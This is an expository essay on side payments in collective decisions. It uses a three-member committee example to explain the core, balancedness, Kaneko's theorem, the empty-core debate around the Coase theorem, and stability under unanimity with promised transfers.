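# Side payments in collective choice: when transfers make a decision stable against coalitions

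## What are side payments, and when is a collective choice stable?

A side payment, or transfer, is money or another transferable benefit that someone gives in connection with a collective decision, in addition to what the decision itself brings. For example, a party leader might add a road to a bill to win over a wavering legislator, or an investor might pay a fellow shareholder for support at the annual meeting. The law forbids or tolerates such payments depending on the setting. Economists have studied them since the 1940s as part of game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each person's result depends on other people's actions as well as their own.

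A vote doesn't show how much the decision matters to the voter. Side payments can make up for this by letting members with a lot at stake compensate members with little at stake. But members can also use them to buy a majority for a decision that does the group more harm than good. A collective choice is stable when no group of members can gain by jointly changing their votes, payments or both.

### A committee of three

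In an example from Kaneko and Wooders's *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*, three members choose between two alternatives, x and y, by majority vote. Members 1 and 2 each get 10 from x and nothing from y. Member 3 gets nothing from x and 15 from y. The values add up to 20 for x and 15 for y, so x is the welfare-maximising alternative, meaning the one with the largest sum of members' values before any transfers.

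If the members cannot pay one another, x wins by two votes to one, and no majority wants to switch to y. Switching would take two votes, so member 1 or member 2 would have to vote for y, giving up 10 and getting nothing back.

If members can pay each other, member 3 can offer member 2 11 units to vote for y. Member 2 then ends up with 11 instead of 10, member 3 keeps 4 of the 15 instead of getting nothing, and y wins.

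| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, no payments | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| y, no payments | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| y, member 3 pays member 2 eleven | 0 | 11 | 4 | 15 |

The deal goes through even though the group as a whole loses 5, because members 2 and 3 bear none of member 1's loss of 10. Payments other than 11 would also work. Members 2 and 3 together have 10 under x and can get 15 from y, so any payment above 10 and below 15 leaves both better off.

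### What the arithmetic assumes

These sums rest on quasi-linear utility, which means that a member's payoff is the value of the winning alternative plus the net transfer:

Uᵢ(a) = uᵢ(a) + tᵢ(a)

Here uᵢ(a) is the value of alternative a to member i, and tᵢ(a) is i's net transfer if a wins, meaning the total i receives minus the total i pays. For member 2 after the deal, U₂(y) = 0 + 11 = 11. *Stabilizing Welfare-Maximizing Decisions via Endogenous Transfers* (Kavner, 2026) uses the same formula in a model where members promise one another money before they vote. Transfers within a group are budget-balanced, so the net transfers for each alternative add up to zero. In the deal over y, they are 0, +11 and −11.

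Quasi-linearity is a substantial assumption. Kaneko and Wooders explain that the difference between what x and y are worth to a member is the amount that member would pay to get x instead of y, and that under quasi-linear utility this amount does not depend on how much money the member has. Economists call this the absence of income effects. Formally, if someone is indifferent between one alternative with a certain sum of money and another alternative with a different sum, adding the same amount to both sums leaves that person indifferent. Member 2 therefore wants at least 10 to give up x, whether rich or poor. The assumption is a fair approximation when the payments are small compared with people's incomes, but a bad one for, say, a village voting on a dam that would flood some of its farms.

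Members must also have enough money to make the payments they would want to make. If member 3 had only 8 units of cash, they could not offer 11, even though y is worth 15 to them. Kaneko and Wooders defend leaving budgets out of the formula on the ground that incomes are large compared with the transfers, but they warn that this defence may fail in large games, where a solution can require more from one person than that person has. Older work in computer science on bribery in elections often gave the briber a fixed budget, whereas Kavner sets no budget and lets members pay whatever is worthwhile to them given the decision. If the decision involves chance, we must also assume that members are risk-neutral, meaning that a sure 5 is as good to them as an even chance of 10 or nothing.

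The formula adds up amounts of money across members and does not require comparing their happiness. The totals are 20 for x and 15 for y. Member 3 would need 15 to accept x in place of y, and members 1 and 2 would together pay up to 20 for x, so they could compensate member 3 in full and have 5 left. This does not show who would feel the loss more. Adding 100 to both of member 3's values would raise the totals to 120 and 115 without changing what anyone is willing to pay. The choice of x is "welfare-maximising" only in this monetary sense, and a reader who thinks that a unit of money matters more to a poor member than to a rich one can still prefer y.

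### Votes and coalitions

Under a quota rule, such as majority or unanimity, a proposal passes if at least κ of the I members vote for it. A winning coalition is a group of at least κ members, enough to impose an alternative. A blocking coalition has enough votes to defeat a proposal. *Unlocking Democratic Efficiency* (Lazrak and Zhang, 2023) gives its minimum size as I − κ + 1. In the committee of three under majority rule, that is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2, so any two members can pass or defeat a proposal. Under unanimity it is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, so each member has a veto. In a committee of four that needs three votes, two members can defeat a proposal but cannot pass one. If the group fails to agree on anything else, it gets the default alternative, often the status quo.

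Kaneko and Wooders write v(S) for the worth of coalition S, the total its members can secure whatever the others do. A majority can choose the alternative, so it can secure the larger of its members' totals under x and y. Members 1 and 2 can get 20 by choosing x, and the other two pairs can each get 15 by choosing y. A single member cannot choose the alternative and can count only on the value of the alternative that is worse for them, which is 0 for each of the three. All three together can get 20.

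The core is the set of payoff divisions that no coalition can improve on for all its members by its own means. A division (a₁, a₂, a₃) belongs to it if the payoffs add up to v(N), the worth of the whole group, and if for every coalition S

Σ aᵢ (over the members i of S) ≥ v(S).

The division that x brings without payments, (10, 10, 0), fails this test, since members 2 and 3 hold 10 + 0 = 10 and could secure 15. Some games have no core division at all, which Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, describes as a situation of strong instability, and the committee of three is one of them once its members can pay each other. (Game theorists also say that a coalition "blocks" a division when it can do better by itself. That is a different thing from having the votes to defeat a proposal.)

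To find the core one needs to know only what each coalition can get. Strong Nash equilibrium, by contrast, is a property of what people actually do, of their votes and promises. An ordinary Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which nobody gains by changing alone, and in voting this is a very weak test. Imagine that all three members vote for y and nobody pays anything. Member 1 would prefer x, but a lone switch still leaves y ahead by two votes to one, so the unanimous vote for y is a Nash equilibrium. In a strong Nash equilibrium no coalition gains either. Write s for everyone's strategies and s′ for the same list after the members of S have changed theirs. Then there must be no coalition S and no such change with

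Uᵢ(s′) > Uᵢ(s) for every member i of S.

The vote for y is unstable because members 1 and 2 can switch together and get 10 each instead of 0. Without payments, the vote in which everyone backs the alternative they prefer is stable. If members can also promise payments, that vote becomes unstable, because member 2 would get 11 instead of 10 and member 3 would get 4 instead of 0.

Definitions differ on how much a coalition's members must gain. Lazrak and Zhang require every member to gain strictly. Kavner requires only that no member loses and at least one gains, so a payment of exactly 10 to member 2 would count. In both models, after a coalition changes its promises, the remaining members vote for whichever alternative is now better for them, payments included.

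The last requirement, individual rationality, is that no participant ends up worse off than at a stated baseline, and the choice of baseline matters a good deal.

### Two ways to upset a choice

A coalitional deviation is a joint change of votes, promises or both by a group whose members expect to gain, or at least not to lose. Kavner points out that such a deviation can upset an agreement in only two ways. An outcome-changing deviation replaces the winning alternative with another, as member 3's offer of 11 does. An outcome-preserving deviation keeps the winning alternative but changes who pays whom.

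The committee of three can illustrate both. Members 1 and 2 know that member 3 may try to buy one of their votes, so they each promise member 3 five units if x wins. The payoffs are then (5, 5, 10). Members 2 and 3 now have 15 between them, which is all they could get from y, and so do members 1 and 3. No pair can gain by switching to y, so there is no longer a risk of an outcome-changing deviation. But members 1 and 2 are a majority, so they can vote for x, cancel the promises and go back to 10 each, which takes away member 3's 10 units.

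Cancelling or reducing a promise is a retraction, and it can lead to the other kind of deviation. If member 1 alone retracts, the payoffs become (10, 5, 5). Members 2 and 3 then get a total of 10, but y is worth 15 to them together, so member 3 has a reason to start buying votes again.

Lazrak and Zhang show that if members can add promises but never retract them, the members of a coalition can all gain only by changing the decision. If the winning alternative stays the same, new promises within the coalition cancel out and new promises to anyone else lower the coalition's total payoff, so its members cannot all gain. A ban on retraction therefore removes every outcome-preserving deviation in their model, but member 3 can still offer member 2 eleven units for y.

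### Who pays, and in what

In the example the members pay each other, so their net transfers add up to zero. A vote buyer is usually someone outside the committee. Suppose a contractor stands to earn 12 from y and pays 11 to member 2 to vote for it. The members' payoffs are then (0, 11, 15), and their net transfers add up to 11. Whether the contractor has made things worse depends on whose values one counts. Among the members x is still better, by 20 to 15, but y is better by 27 to 20 if the contractor's 12 is included.

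Political side payments are often made in kind. Lazrak and Zhang treat amendments to a bill as transfers between legislators, since the benefit arrives only if the bill passes. They cite the concessions made to win enough votes for the US Affordable Care Act of 2010, including the removal of a public insurance option. Earmarks (funds for projects in a particular legislator's district) fit the same description, as do the better terms that creditors get in a bankruptcy plan they vote on and the public jobs that a politician gives supporters after winning. Many of these are outcome-contingent promises, meaning that the recipient collects if a particular alternative wins, however he or she voted. In logrolling, legislators compensate each other with votes on other issues.

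The assumption that a transfer moves payoff one for one can fail when payments are made in kind. Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in the chapter *Majority Rule, Game Theory, and Pareto Optimality*, imagine three people who start with 1/3 of a unit each. A majority of two taxes away the whole unit and spends it on repairs to their own two roads, which are worth only 5/6 of what they cost. Each of the two ends up with 5/12, slightly more than they started with, while the other person has nothing and 1/6 of the unit is lost. If the two had taken the money instead, they would have had 1/2 each.

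### From 1944 to 1962

Side payments have been part of game theory since its beginning. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that everyone wants money, that it moves freely from person to person, and that it is the same thing as satisfaction. They saw that a member of a profitable coalition may have to pay a partner to stay, and that groups can overturn one proposal after another in a circle, with none of them best. The core goes back to Francis Edgeworth's "final settlements" of 1881; Serrano credits Donald Gillies with bringing it into game theory in 1959. That same year Robert Aumann published *Acceptable points in general cooperative n-person games*, the origin of strong equilibrium, followed by *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* (1960), on games in which the players know every earlier move. Buchanan and Tullock then applied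 side payments to politics. Full side payments, they wrote, in effect turn a vote into a property right that its owner can sell. Even a dictator who would get 5 from spending a grant on one road will sell the decision to a neighbour who would get 10 from another. They concluded that any decision rule, combined with full side payments, takes the group to a point where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, and that only unanimity is sure to get there without making anyone worse off on the way. If they are right, the committee of three cannot stay at (0, 11, 4), because its members could return to x and share the 20 as (1, 12, 7), which is better for all of them.

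## Do freely negotiated payments stabilise a majority decision?

The division (1, 12, 7) would be better for all three members than (0, 11, 4), but it would not last either. Members 1 and 3 get only 8 between them, but as a majority they can choose y and share 15. If member 3 then pays member 1 six units, the payoffs become (6, 0, 9). Buchanan and Tullock were right that the members always have a reason to leave an inefficient outcome, but in this committee they also have a reason to leave the efficient ones.

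### What each coalition can secure

For a majority vote among n members, with any number of alternatives, Kaneko and Wooders define the worth of a coalition S as

v(S) = the largest total, over all alternatives x, of uᵢ(x) for the members i of S, if S has more than n/2 members;

v(S) = the smallest such total, if S has n/2 members or fewer.

A majority cannot make anyone outside it pay. The second line is a pessimistic estimate of what a minority can get. A more generous estimate would let coalitions demand more, which can only make a stable division harder to find.

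With the committee's values of 20, 15 and 15 for the three pairs, a core division must satisfy

a₁ + a₂ ≥ 20,  a₁ + a₃ ≥ 15,  a₂ + a₃ ≥ 15.

Each payoff appears twice in these conditions, so adding the conditions together gives 2(a₁ + a₂ + a₃) ≥ 50. The members therefore need at least 25 in total, but the best alternative yields only 20. However they divide the 20, at least one pair can do better by itself. Payoffs of 10, 10 and 5 would satisfy every pair, but somebody outside the committee would have to provide the missing 5.

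The following deals take the committee all the way round and back to where it started.

| Who makes the deal | What they agree | Payoffs of members 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | x, no payments | (10, 10, 0) |
| Members 2 and 3 | y, member 3 pays member 2 eleven | (0, 11, 4) |
| Members 1 and 2 | x, member 1 pays member 2 two | (8, 12, 0) |
| Members 1 and 3 | y, member 3 pays member 1 nine | (9, 0, 6) |
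| Members 1 and 2 | x, no payments | (10, 10, 0) |

Both partners gain from every deal, but the member left out can always offer one of them a better one. Two of the four deals are for y, so a committee that spent equal time at each stage would get 17.5 on average instead of 20. Real committees do stop somewhere, and an empty core means only that some majority could still gain by reopening the decision, wherever they stop.

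### The balancedness condition

Adding up the pairs is a special case of a general test that Olga Bondareva published in 1963 and Shapley (1967), in *On balanced sets and cores*, also established. Give each coalition S a weight w(S) between 0 and 1, in such a way that for every member the weights of the coalitions containing that member add up to 1. A game with side payments has a non-empty core if and only if, for every such set of weights,

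Σ w(S) v(S) ≤ v(N).

Game theorists call a game that passes this test balanced. Serrano suggests thinking of the weights as shares of time. Each member divides one unit of time among coalitions, and all the members of a coalition give it the same share. The game is balanced if the whole group can make at least as much as any such timetable yields. In the committee, each member can spend half their time in each of the two pairs they belong to. This timetable yields ½(20 + 15 + 15) = 25, but the whole group can make only 20, so the game is not balanced.

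The weights need not be equal. Shapley and Shubik (1968), in *On Market Games*, give a four-player example in which player 1 spends a third of the time with each of the others, and players 2, 3 and 4 spend their remaining two thirds together. They also point out that if coalitions never lose by merging, one can skip many weightings. With three players, one then needs to check only the weighting that gives each pair a half, so the sum above is enough.

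One direction of the proof starts with a division a in the core, where the payoffs to each coalition S add up to at least v(S). Multiplying these inequalities by the weights and adding them gives every aᵢ a total weight of 1, so the weighted sum of the v(S) cannot exceed v(N). The other direction uses linear programming, which finds the best value of a sum under linear constraints. It shows that the smallest total that would satisfy every coalition equals the largest weighted sum, which is 25 in the committee.

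### Kaneko's theorem

Mamoru Kaneko proved in 1975, in a theorem that Kaneko and Wooders restate, that the core of a majority game is non-empty if and only if a single alternative x* gives every majority its largest total value. The core then consists of one division, in which the group chooses x* and nobody pays anybody.

The proof needs only addition, and it works for any quota κ smaller than the number of members n. Let x* be a welfare-maximising alternative, so that v(N) is the sum of all the uᵢ(x*), and suppose that a is a core division. Any coalition S of exactly κ members could impose x* itself, so v(S) is at least what x* gives its members:

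Σ aᵢ ≥ v(S) ≥ Σ uᵢ(x*), summing over the members i of S.

Now add these inequalities over all coalitions of κ members. Everybody belongs to the same number of them, say m. The left-hand sides add up to m · v(N), and so do the right-hand sides. None of the inequalities can then be strict. It follows that v(S) = Σ uᵢ(x*) for every such coalition, which means that x* is the best alternative for each of them. (Averaging over their subgroups shows that it is also best for larger coalitions.)

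It also follows that the net transfers aᵢ − uᵢ(x*) add up to zero within every coalition of κ members. Swapping one member of a coalition for an outsider leaves the sum at zero, so the two people have the same net transfer. This holds for any two people, so all net transfers are equal, and since they add up to zero, each is zero. Conversely, if x* is best for every winning coalition, then x* without payments is in the core, because winning coalitions already have the most they could get and losing ones have at least their minimum.

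Supermajority rules usually include a default alternative, which a blocking minority can keep in place. The minority's members may then be able to secure more than their minimum. This adds demands that a stable decision must meet and removes none, so a common best alternative is still necessary for stability but may no longer be enough.

Kaneko's result implies that side payments cannot make an unsafe majority decision safe, and that if the core is non-empty, the decision was already safe without them. To check an alternative x* against a rival y, we add up the gains from x* over y for the κ members who gain least. The total must not be negative. In the committee, the gains are 10, 10 and −15. The two smallest sum to 10 − 15 = −5, so x fails.

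In a variant that Kaneko and Wooders discuss, y is worth nothing to member 3. The core is then the single division (10, 10, 0). The threat of payments helps to maintain this division. If member 1 got 4 units from member 2, making the payoffs (14, 6, 0), members 2 and 3 could form a majority for x without member 1. Member 2 would give 2 units to member 3 and keep 8.

The core is non-empty as long as y is worth no more than 10 to member 3. Above that it is empty, however much member 3 values y. Suppose y is worth 100 to member 3, which makes it by far the better alternative. Member 3 can pay the other two 10 each, giving payoffs of (10, 10, 80). But members 1 and 3, who together receive 90 of the 100, are a majority and can keep y, pay member 2 nothing and share the extra 10. The instability here comes entirely from an outcome-preserving deviation.

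A decision can also be unstable when the group is large and the majority lopsided. Suppose 90 of 100 members each gain 1 unit from x over y, while the other 10 each lose 5. Then x has a majority of 90 to 10 and a total advantage of 40. Yet the 10 losers need only 41 more votes, which they can buy for slightly more than 41 units to avoid a loss of 50. A higher quota can help. If x is the status quo and replacing it takes 60 votes, the losers need 50 more votes at more than 1 unit each, which is more than the change is worth to them. The proof covers that rule too, but x now passes the test, and again nobody needs to pay.

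### Members with a veto

The proof uses the fact that any κ members can win, which is no longer true if one member has a veto. Suppose the committee of three still decides by majority, but no alternative passes without member 3. Members 1 and 2 can no longer secure 20 by themselves, and their guaranteed total falls to 0. The remaining conditions are a₁ + a₃ ≥ 15 and a₂ + a₃ ≥ 15, and the division (5, 5, 10) meets both. In this division, members 1 and 2 each pay member 3 five units, which they could cancel together under plain majority rule but cannot when member 3 has a veto.

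If member 1 holds the veto instead, members 1 and 2 can still secure 20 and members 1 and 3 can secure 15, but members 2 and 3 can secure nothing. Member 3 then gets 0 in every core division and member 1 gets at least 15. Member 2 has to pay member 1 at least 5 to keep member 1 from siding with member 3. In both cases, no coalition can overturn x without the veto holder's consent, so a large enough payment to the veto holder makes x stable. Under unanimity, every member holds such a veto.

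### Dividing a fixed sum

Kaneko's condition fails most clearly when the group is deciding only how to divide money. If three people divide one dollar by majority vote, any two of them can take all of it. For a division to be stable, each pair must therefore get at least $1, which requires a total of $1.50. Kaneko and Wooders note that allowing side payments changes nothing here, because the alternatives are already divisions of money.

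The size of the group and the height of the quota make little difference. If κ of n members can take the dollar, balanced weights on all coalitions of that size sum to n/κ, which exceeds 1 whenever κ is less than n. Even if a group of 100 needs 99 votes, any 99 can take whatever the remaining member has, so no division is safe unless everyone has nothing. Most decisions combine a choice that affects the total with a dispute over shares. Side payments add such a dispute to decisions that would not otherwise have one.

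### The Coase theorem and the empty core

Economists found the same difficulty outside voting. In 1960 Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining costs nothing and the law is clear about who may do what, neighbours in a dispute over smoke, for example, will agree on the arrangement with the greatest total value, whichever of them the law favours. This became known as the Coase theorem. With two parties the core cannot be empty, since each party's only alternative to an agreement is to act alone. In 1981 Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen published an example with three parties in which the core is empty.

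Smoke from factories A and B raises the costs of a laundry, C. The three firms' profits per period depend on which of them make agreements with each other.

| Firms in agreement | Joint profit in dollars |
|---|---|
| A alone | 3,000 |
| B alone | 8,000 |
| C alone | 24,000 |
| A and B | 15,000 |
| A and C | 31,000 |
| B and C | 36,000 |
| All three (both factories close) | 40,000 |

If the factories are liable for the damage, they close and the laundry earns the 40,000, because together they could offer at most 15,000 for permission to run and the smoke would cost the laundry 16,000. If they are not liable, the laundry must pay them to close. By the balancedness test, a stable agreement then needs half the sum of 15,000, 31,000 and 36,000, which is 41,000, but only 40,000 is available. Guzzini and Palestrini (2009), in *The empty core in the Coase theorem*, show how this shortfall makes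 every three-way deal vulnerable. Vind (1992), in *The Empty Core or the Empty Theorem*, quotes Aivazian and Callen's conclusion that the Coase theorem cannot be proved for a game with an empty core.

In *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core*, a comment published alongside the original article, Coase accepted the article's arithmetic but not its conclusion. He took a three-way agreement that paid A, B and C 4,750, 9,750 and 25,500 and let pairs of firms break away in turn, with each pair splitting its gain equally. The firms never reach a lasting deal, but their average profits soon settle at about 4,333, 9,333 and 25,333. All three earn less from endless renegotiation than under the original agreement, and they can foresee this.

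The same is true of the committee. Over the cycle in the table above, the members average 6.75, 8.25 and 2.5, so each would get more if they chose x for good and divided the 20 as (7.5, 9, 3.5). But members 2 and 3 would then have 12.5 between them and could still take 15. Everyone would like the bargaining to end, but the temptation to make one more deal remains. Coase said he would not insist on this part of his argument.

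He put more weight on the contracts. In Aivazian and Callen's example, a firm can leave an agreement at any time, whereas real contracts run for a period and carry penalties. Suppose each factory owes the laundry 10,000 per period if it starts up again, and the laundry owes 20,000 to any factory it leaves out of a new deal. Then nobody gains by breaking the three-way agreement, and all three have reason to accept these clauses.

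That works once all three have signed. For cases where two sign first, Guzzini and Palestrini describe a solution from the economist Peter Bernholz, which makes every contract binding unless all its parties agree to release one another. A two-firm deal plus the third firm's separate profit always totals 39,000, so all three can gain by moving to 40,000, and after that none can leave. In the committee, members 2 and 3 might sign first for (0, 11, 4) and then agree with member 1 on (1, 12, 7). The group still ends up at x, but the order of signing decides who gets what, and member 1 gets only 1 because it signed late. All this depends on members being unable to retract freely.

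Guzzini and Palestrini let the parties break contracts freely but assume that every breach damages the offender's reputation and makes the next contract more expensive. If this cost is high enough, the three-way agreement holds, and two parties who have made a deal will then include the third. Guzzini and Palestrini add that a high cost does not guarantee that the parties will reach an agreement in the first place, and they claim the result only for this example.

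Ordinary negotiating costs have a less certain effect. In 2003 Aivazian and Callen assumed that the cost of an agreement rises more than proportionally with the number of parties, and found that such costs make an empty core more likely. This is because the balancedness test compares one three-party agreement with three two-party agreements at half weight. Costs widen the gap between the two sides if a three-party agreement costs more than one and a half times as much as a two-party one, and narrow it if it costs less. Robson's *Transaction Costs can Encourage Coasean Bargaining* (2012) shows that the original example has a core if a three-party agreement costs 3,000 and a two-party one about 2,667. The parties then share 37,000, which is less than the 39,000 they would have had from two-party deals that cost nothing.

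Robson also argues that the problem is rare. If the factories could make only 12,000 together instead of 15,000, satisfying every pair would take 39,500 and the three-way agreement would be stable. Treating all possible gains from two-party deals as equally likely, he calculates that a core exists in five cases out of six. That assumption has only its simplicity to recommend it, and the figure does not apply to committees anyway. The laundry and one factory cannot stop the other factory's smoke, but a majority in a committee can choose the welfare-maximising alternative without anyone else's consent. Every pair in a committee of three can therefore secure at least what that alternative gives its two members. Added over the three pairs, these amounts equal twice the group's total, which is the most a core allows. If even one pair can do better with another alternative, the core is empty.

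### Predictions when the core is empty

Game theorists have proposed weaker standards that still pick out some divisions. One is von Neumann and Morgenstern's stable set, a set of divisions chosen so that no coalition both wants to and can replace one division in the set with another in it, while for every division outside the set, some coalition wants to and can replace it with one inside. One stable set for the committee consists of (10, 10, 0) and two lines of divisions, one from (10, 5, 5) to (12.5, 0, 7.5) and the other from (5, 10, 5) to (0, 12.5, 7.5). Members 2 and 3 can still upset (10, 10, 0) by taking 11 and 4. But members 1 and 3 can respond by taking 10 and 5, their shares in (10, 5, 5), so the departure does not last.

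Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought of a stable set as a standard of behaviour that a society has come to accept. Most games have many stable sets, and which one a society adopts depends on its history. Some games have none. For example, Shapley and Shubik construct a market with ten traders that has a core but no stable set.

The bargaining set, developed by Robert Aumann, Morton Davis and Michael Maschler, consists of the divisions for which every objection can be met with an equally good counteroffer. For example, member 3 may object to member 1's share by pointing to a better deal with member 2. The objection fails if member 1 can offer member 2 at least as much and still keep the same payoff. The committee's bargaining set contains only one division, (25/3, 25/3, 10/3), in which the group chooses x and members 1 and 2 each pay member 3 five thirds of a unit. *Bargaining Sets of Majority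 Voting Games* (Holzman, Peleg and Sudhölter, 2007) shows that when members cannot pay each other, even the bargaining set can be empty if there are four or more alternatives. A later version by Andreu Mas-Colell can be empty if there are six or more. With many voters and random preferences, though, both versions are almost always nonempty.

The nucleolus gives the same division. It minimises the largest shortfall between what a coalition could secure and what it receives, then the next largest, and so on. Every game has exactly one nucleolus. At (25/3, 25/3, 10/3) each pair is 10/3 short, so the division would hold if breaking away cost every pair at least that much. Kaneko and Wooders doubt that the nucleolus describes behaviour, since it is unclear why the members would compare the dissatisfaction of different coalitions or try to minimise it. All these calculations consider only divisions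 of the full 20, so they assume that x is chosen and predict who pays whom.

Foresight might do more to stabilise a committee's decision. Rubinstein (1980), in *Stability of Decision Systems under Majority Rule*, supposes that people refuse to join a majority for change if a further change could leave them worse off than they are now. He proves that when the number of alternatives is finite and nobody is indifferent between any two of them, at least one is stable in this sense. Side payments violate both conditions, but the committee's members could still be cautious in the same way. At (10, 10, 0), member 2 would turn down the 11 units from member 3, because members 1 and 3 could then make a deal that leaves member 2 with nothing. But the same caution would also keep the committee at (0, 11, 4). Member 2 would not return to x with member 1, even for 12, because member 1 might then make a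 deal with member 3. Member 3 would not leave member 2 either, for fear that the other two would then make a deal. Rubinstein concedes that some of his stable alternatives can be ones that everyone would exchange for another, and here y can stay in place although all three members would prefer x with the payoffs (1, 12, 7).

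## Why do payments work when everyone must agree?

Suppose now that the committee of three can choose x only if all three members agree, and that y is the default. Without payments y stands, because member 3 would lose 15 by agreeing to x. Members 1 and 2 together gain 20 from x, so they can pay member 3 15 to accept it and keep 5. If they pay 7.5 each, the payoffs are (2.5, 2.5, 15). If they offer less than 15 in total, member 3 votes for y and they get nothing.

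Under what Kavner calls the consensus rule, an alternative wins only if every member ranks it first, and otherwise the default stands. Buchanan and Tullock had already argued in *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of their 1962 book, that such a rule tests whether the people who gain from a change could compensate those who lose. Their example is a smoking factory chimney. If the smoke costs the neighbours more than cleaning it up would cost the firm, everyone can agree to a scheme that taxes the neighbours and subsidises the firm's equipment. They conclude that if no such scheme can win everyone's consent, even when negotiating costs nothing, the damage is not worth removing.

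### A core with many divisions

A coalition that leaves out even one member cannot choose a new alternative. It can only keep the default, a*. Its worth is therefore

v(S) = Σ uᵢ(a*) (over the members i of S), if S is smaller than the whole group;

v(N) = the largest total, over all alternatives, of everyone's values.

A division is in the core if it adds up to v(N) and gives each member at least uᵢ(a*). Adding up the members' conditions gives the conditions for larger coalitions. Since v(N) is at least as large as the default's total, such a division always exists. In the committee, the conditions are a₁ ≥ 0, a₂ ≥ 0 and a₃ ≥ 15, with a total of 20. The members can divide the surplus, the 5 units by which x beats y, in any way they like, so the core contains (2.5, 2.5, 15), (5, 0, 15) and (0, 0, 20). Under majority rule, overlapping pairs could each demand more than their share of 20, but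 here each member demands only what the default is worth to them, and these demands add up to 15 of the 20 units.

The same is true of dividing a fixed sum. In the lecture notes *Coalitional games*, three players receive one unit only if all of them cooperate, and the core contains every split in which no share is negative. *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2009) gives the general result for games in which a coalition wins either everything or nothing. The core is empty unless at least one player is indispensable, in which case it consists of every division of the winnings among the indispensable players alone.

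Bachrach and colleagues also ask how much money an outsider would have to add to make an empty core non-empty. If any κ of n equal members can take one dollar, the smallest sufficient subsidy is n/κ − 1 dollars. For a group of 100, that is 96 cents if 51 votes are enough, about one cent if 99 are needed, and zero only if all 100 must agree.

If x is the default instead of y, nobody has to pay. Member 3 would have to pay members 1 and 2 a total of 20 to accept y, but would gain only 15 from it. The core then contains only the division (10, 10, 0). The committee ends up with x under either default, as Coase would have predicted, but member 3 is at least 15 better off if the default is y.

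### Promises, votes and deviations

Kavner models how the members reach a division and what happens if somebody tries to change it, neither of which the core describes. Before the vote, members can promise transfers that depend on which alternative is chosen, and they can do so for any alternative. Kavner calls these promises contracts. Each member then ranks the alternatives by payoff, including net transfers, and a fixed order of the alternatives breaks any ties.

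A deviating coalition cannot change the promises that outsiders have made. Outsiders vote truthfully on their new payoffs, so if member 1 cuts a promise to member 3, member 1 must reckon with a new vote from member 3. (This assumption matters: Kavner shows that if outsiders keep their old votes, there may be no stable outcome even with two members.)

Kavner calls a deviation individually rational if no member of the coalition loses by it, though outsiders may. Kavner's solution, the individually rational strong Nash equilibrium, must withstand every such deviation. It must also be reachable from the starting point, where everyone votes truthfully and nobody has promised anything, by a move that leaves none of the members who make it worse off.

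The remaining ingredient is full coverage. An alternative b has full coverage if, with all promised payments included, every member likes it at least as much as any other alternative:

Uᵢ(b) ≥ Uᵢ(a) for every member i and every alternative a.

With the payments of 7.5 each, x has full coverage because it gives the members (2.5, 2.5, 15), while y gives them (0, 0, 15), so no member does worse under x. Only a welfare-maximising alternative can have full coverage. If b has full coverage, each member gets at least as much from b as from any other alternative a, after transfers. Adding these inequalities over all members cancels the transfers, so b's total value is at least as large as a's.

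Member 3 is indifferent between x and y at these payoffs, so the result depends on a tie-breaking order that favours x. If ties went to y, members 1 and 2 would have to offer slightly more than 15. But whatever they added, either could take back half without losing member 3's vote, so no amount would be stable. A smallest unit of currency would solve this problem.

The members also have to act together, because neither member 1 nor member 2 can profitably pay 15 alone for an alternative worth 10. Staying at y without payments is therefore an ordinary Nash equilibrium, although all three could do better. Lazrak and Zhang give a similar example, a reform worth −4, 2 and 3 to three members who must all agree. Neither supporter gains enough to pay the opponent 4 alone, but together they gain 5. Under unanimity, then, a coalition can move the committee out of an inferior default, whereas in a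 majority vote coalitions kept it from settling.

### Three conditions for stability

Theorem 1 of Kavner's paper states that a combination of votes and promises is an individually rational strong Nash equilibrium under the consensus rule if and only if it meets three conditions.

1. The members can reach it from the truthful vote without payments by an individually rational move, or it is that truthful vote.
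2. The chosen alternative maximises welfare and has full coverage.
3. No member who receives money for the chosen alternative has slack that the payers could take back.

The welfare requirement in condition 2 follows because the whole group can always leave an inferior alternative and share the gain. Full coverage keeps the group from going back to the default. At (2.5, 2.5, 15), member 3 would prefer y to x only if somebody added money to the 15 that y already gives member 3. Member 1 or member 2 would then end up below zero, whereas x gives each of them 2.5.

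Condition 3 deals with deviations that leave the outcome unchanged. Slack is the amount a recipient could lose and still rank the chosen alternative first. Suppose members 1 and 2 promise 8.5 each, which gives payoffs of (1.5, 1.5, 17). Member 3 now strictly prefers x. Member 1 can cut their promise to 6.5 without asking anyone, and member 3 will still vote for x with a payoff of 15.

Promises attached to other alternatives can hide the fact that a payment is larger than necessary. Suppose member 1 has also promised member 3 two units if y wins. Member 3 would then get 17 either way and would turn against x if the payment for x fell. But y would leave member 1 with −2, so member 1 has no reason to keep that promise. Member 1 can cancel it and cut the payment for x by 2 at the same time, which brings member 3 back to 15. Kavner's general condition covers recipients with several next-best alternatives.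 The payers can take back some money if the recipient is being paid at every one of these alternatives and each has a payer who strictly prefers the chosen alternative.

Taking money back is harder when every payer at some next-best alternative c is indifferent between c and the chosen alternative b. A payer who withdrew a unit from c would then prefer c to b, and so stop ranking b first, unless that payer also received the unit saved under b. Only one person can receive that unit, so the original recipient loses money if the same payer is in this position at every such alternative. The original recipient keeps the money if different alternatives would require giving the unit to different payers.

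This last complication cannot arise with only two alternatives. Anyone who has promised money if the default is chosen would get less from the default than its original value, while the chosen alternative must give them at least that value. They therefore strictly prefer the chosen alternative and can withdraw their promise to pay for the default. As a result, every recipient ends up with exactly what the default was originally worth to them.

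Theorem 1 is meant for groups whose default is not already the best alternative. If x is the default in the committee of three, x stands, but it does not have full coverage because member 3 ranks y first. Read literally, the theorem would exclude this case, but Kavner proves separately that the truthful vote is stable whenever it already selects a welfare-maximising alternative.

### Working out the payments

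Kavner also gives an algorithm that finds one equilibrium when the default is not the best alternative. It ranks the alternatives by total value and attaches no payments to the default. For any alternative with a lower total than the default, it divides the value in the same proportions as the default does, so nobody prefers that alternative.

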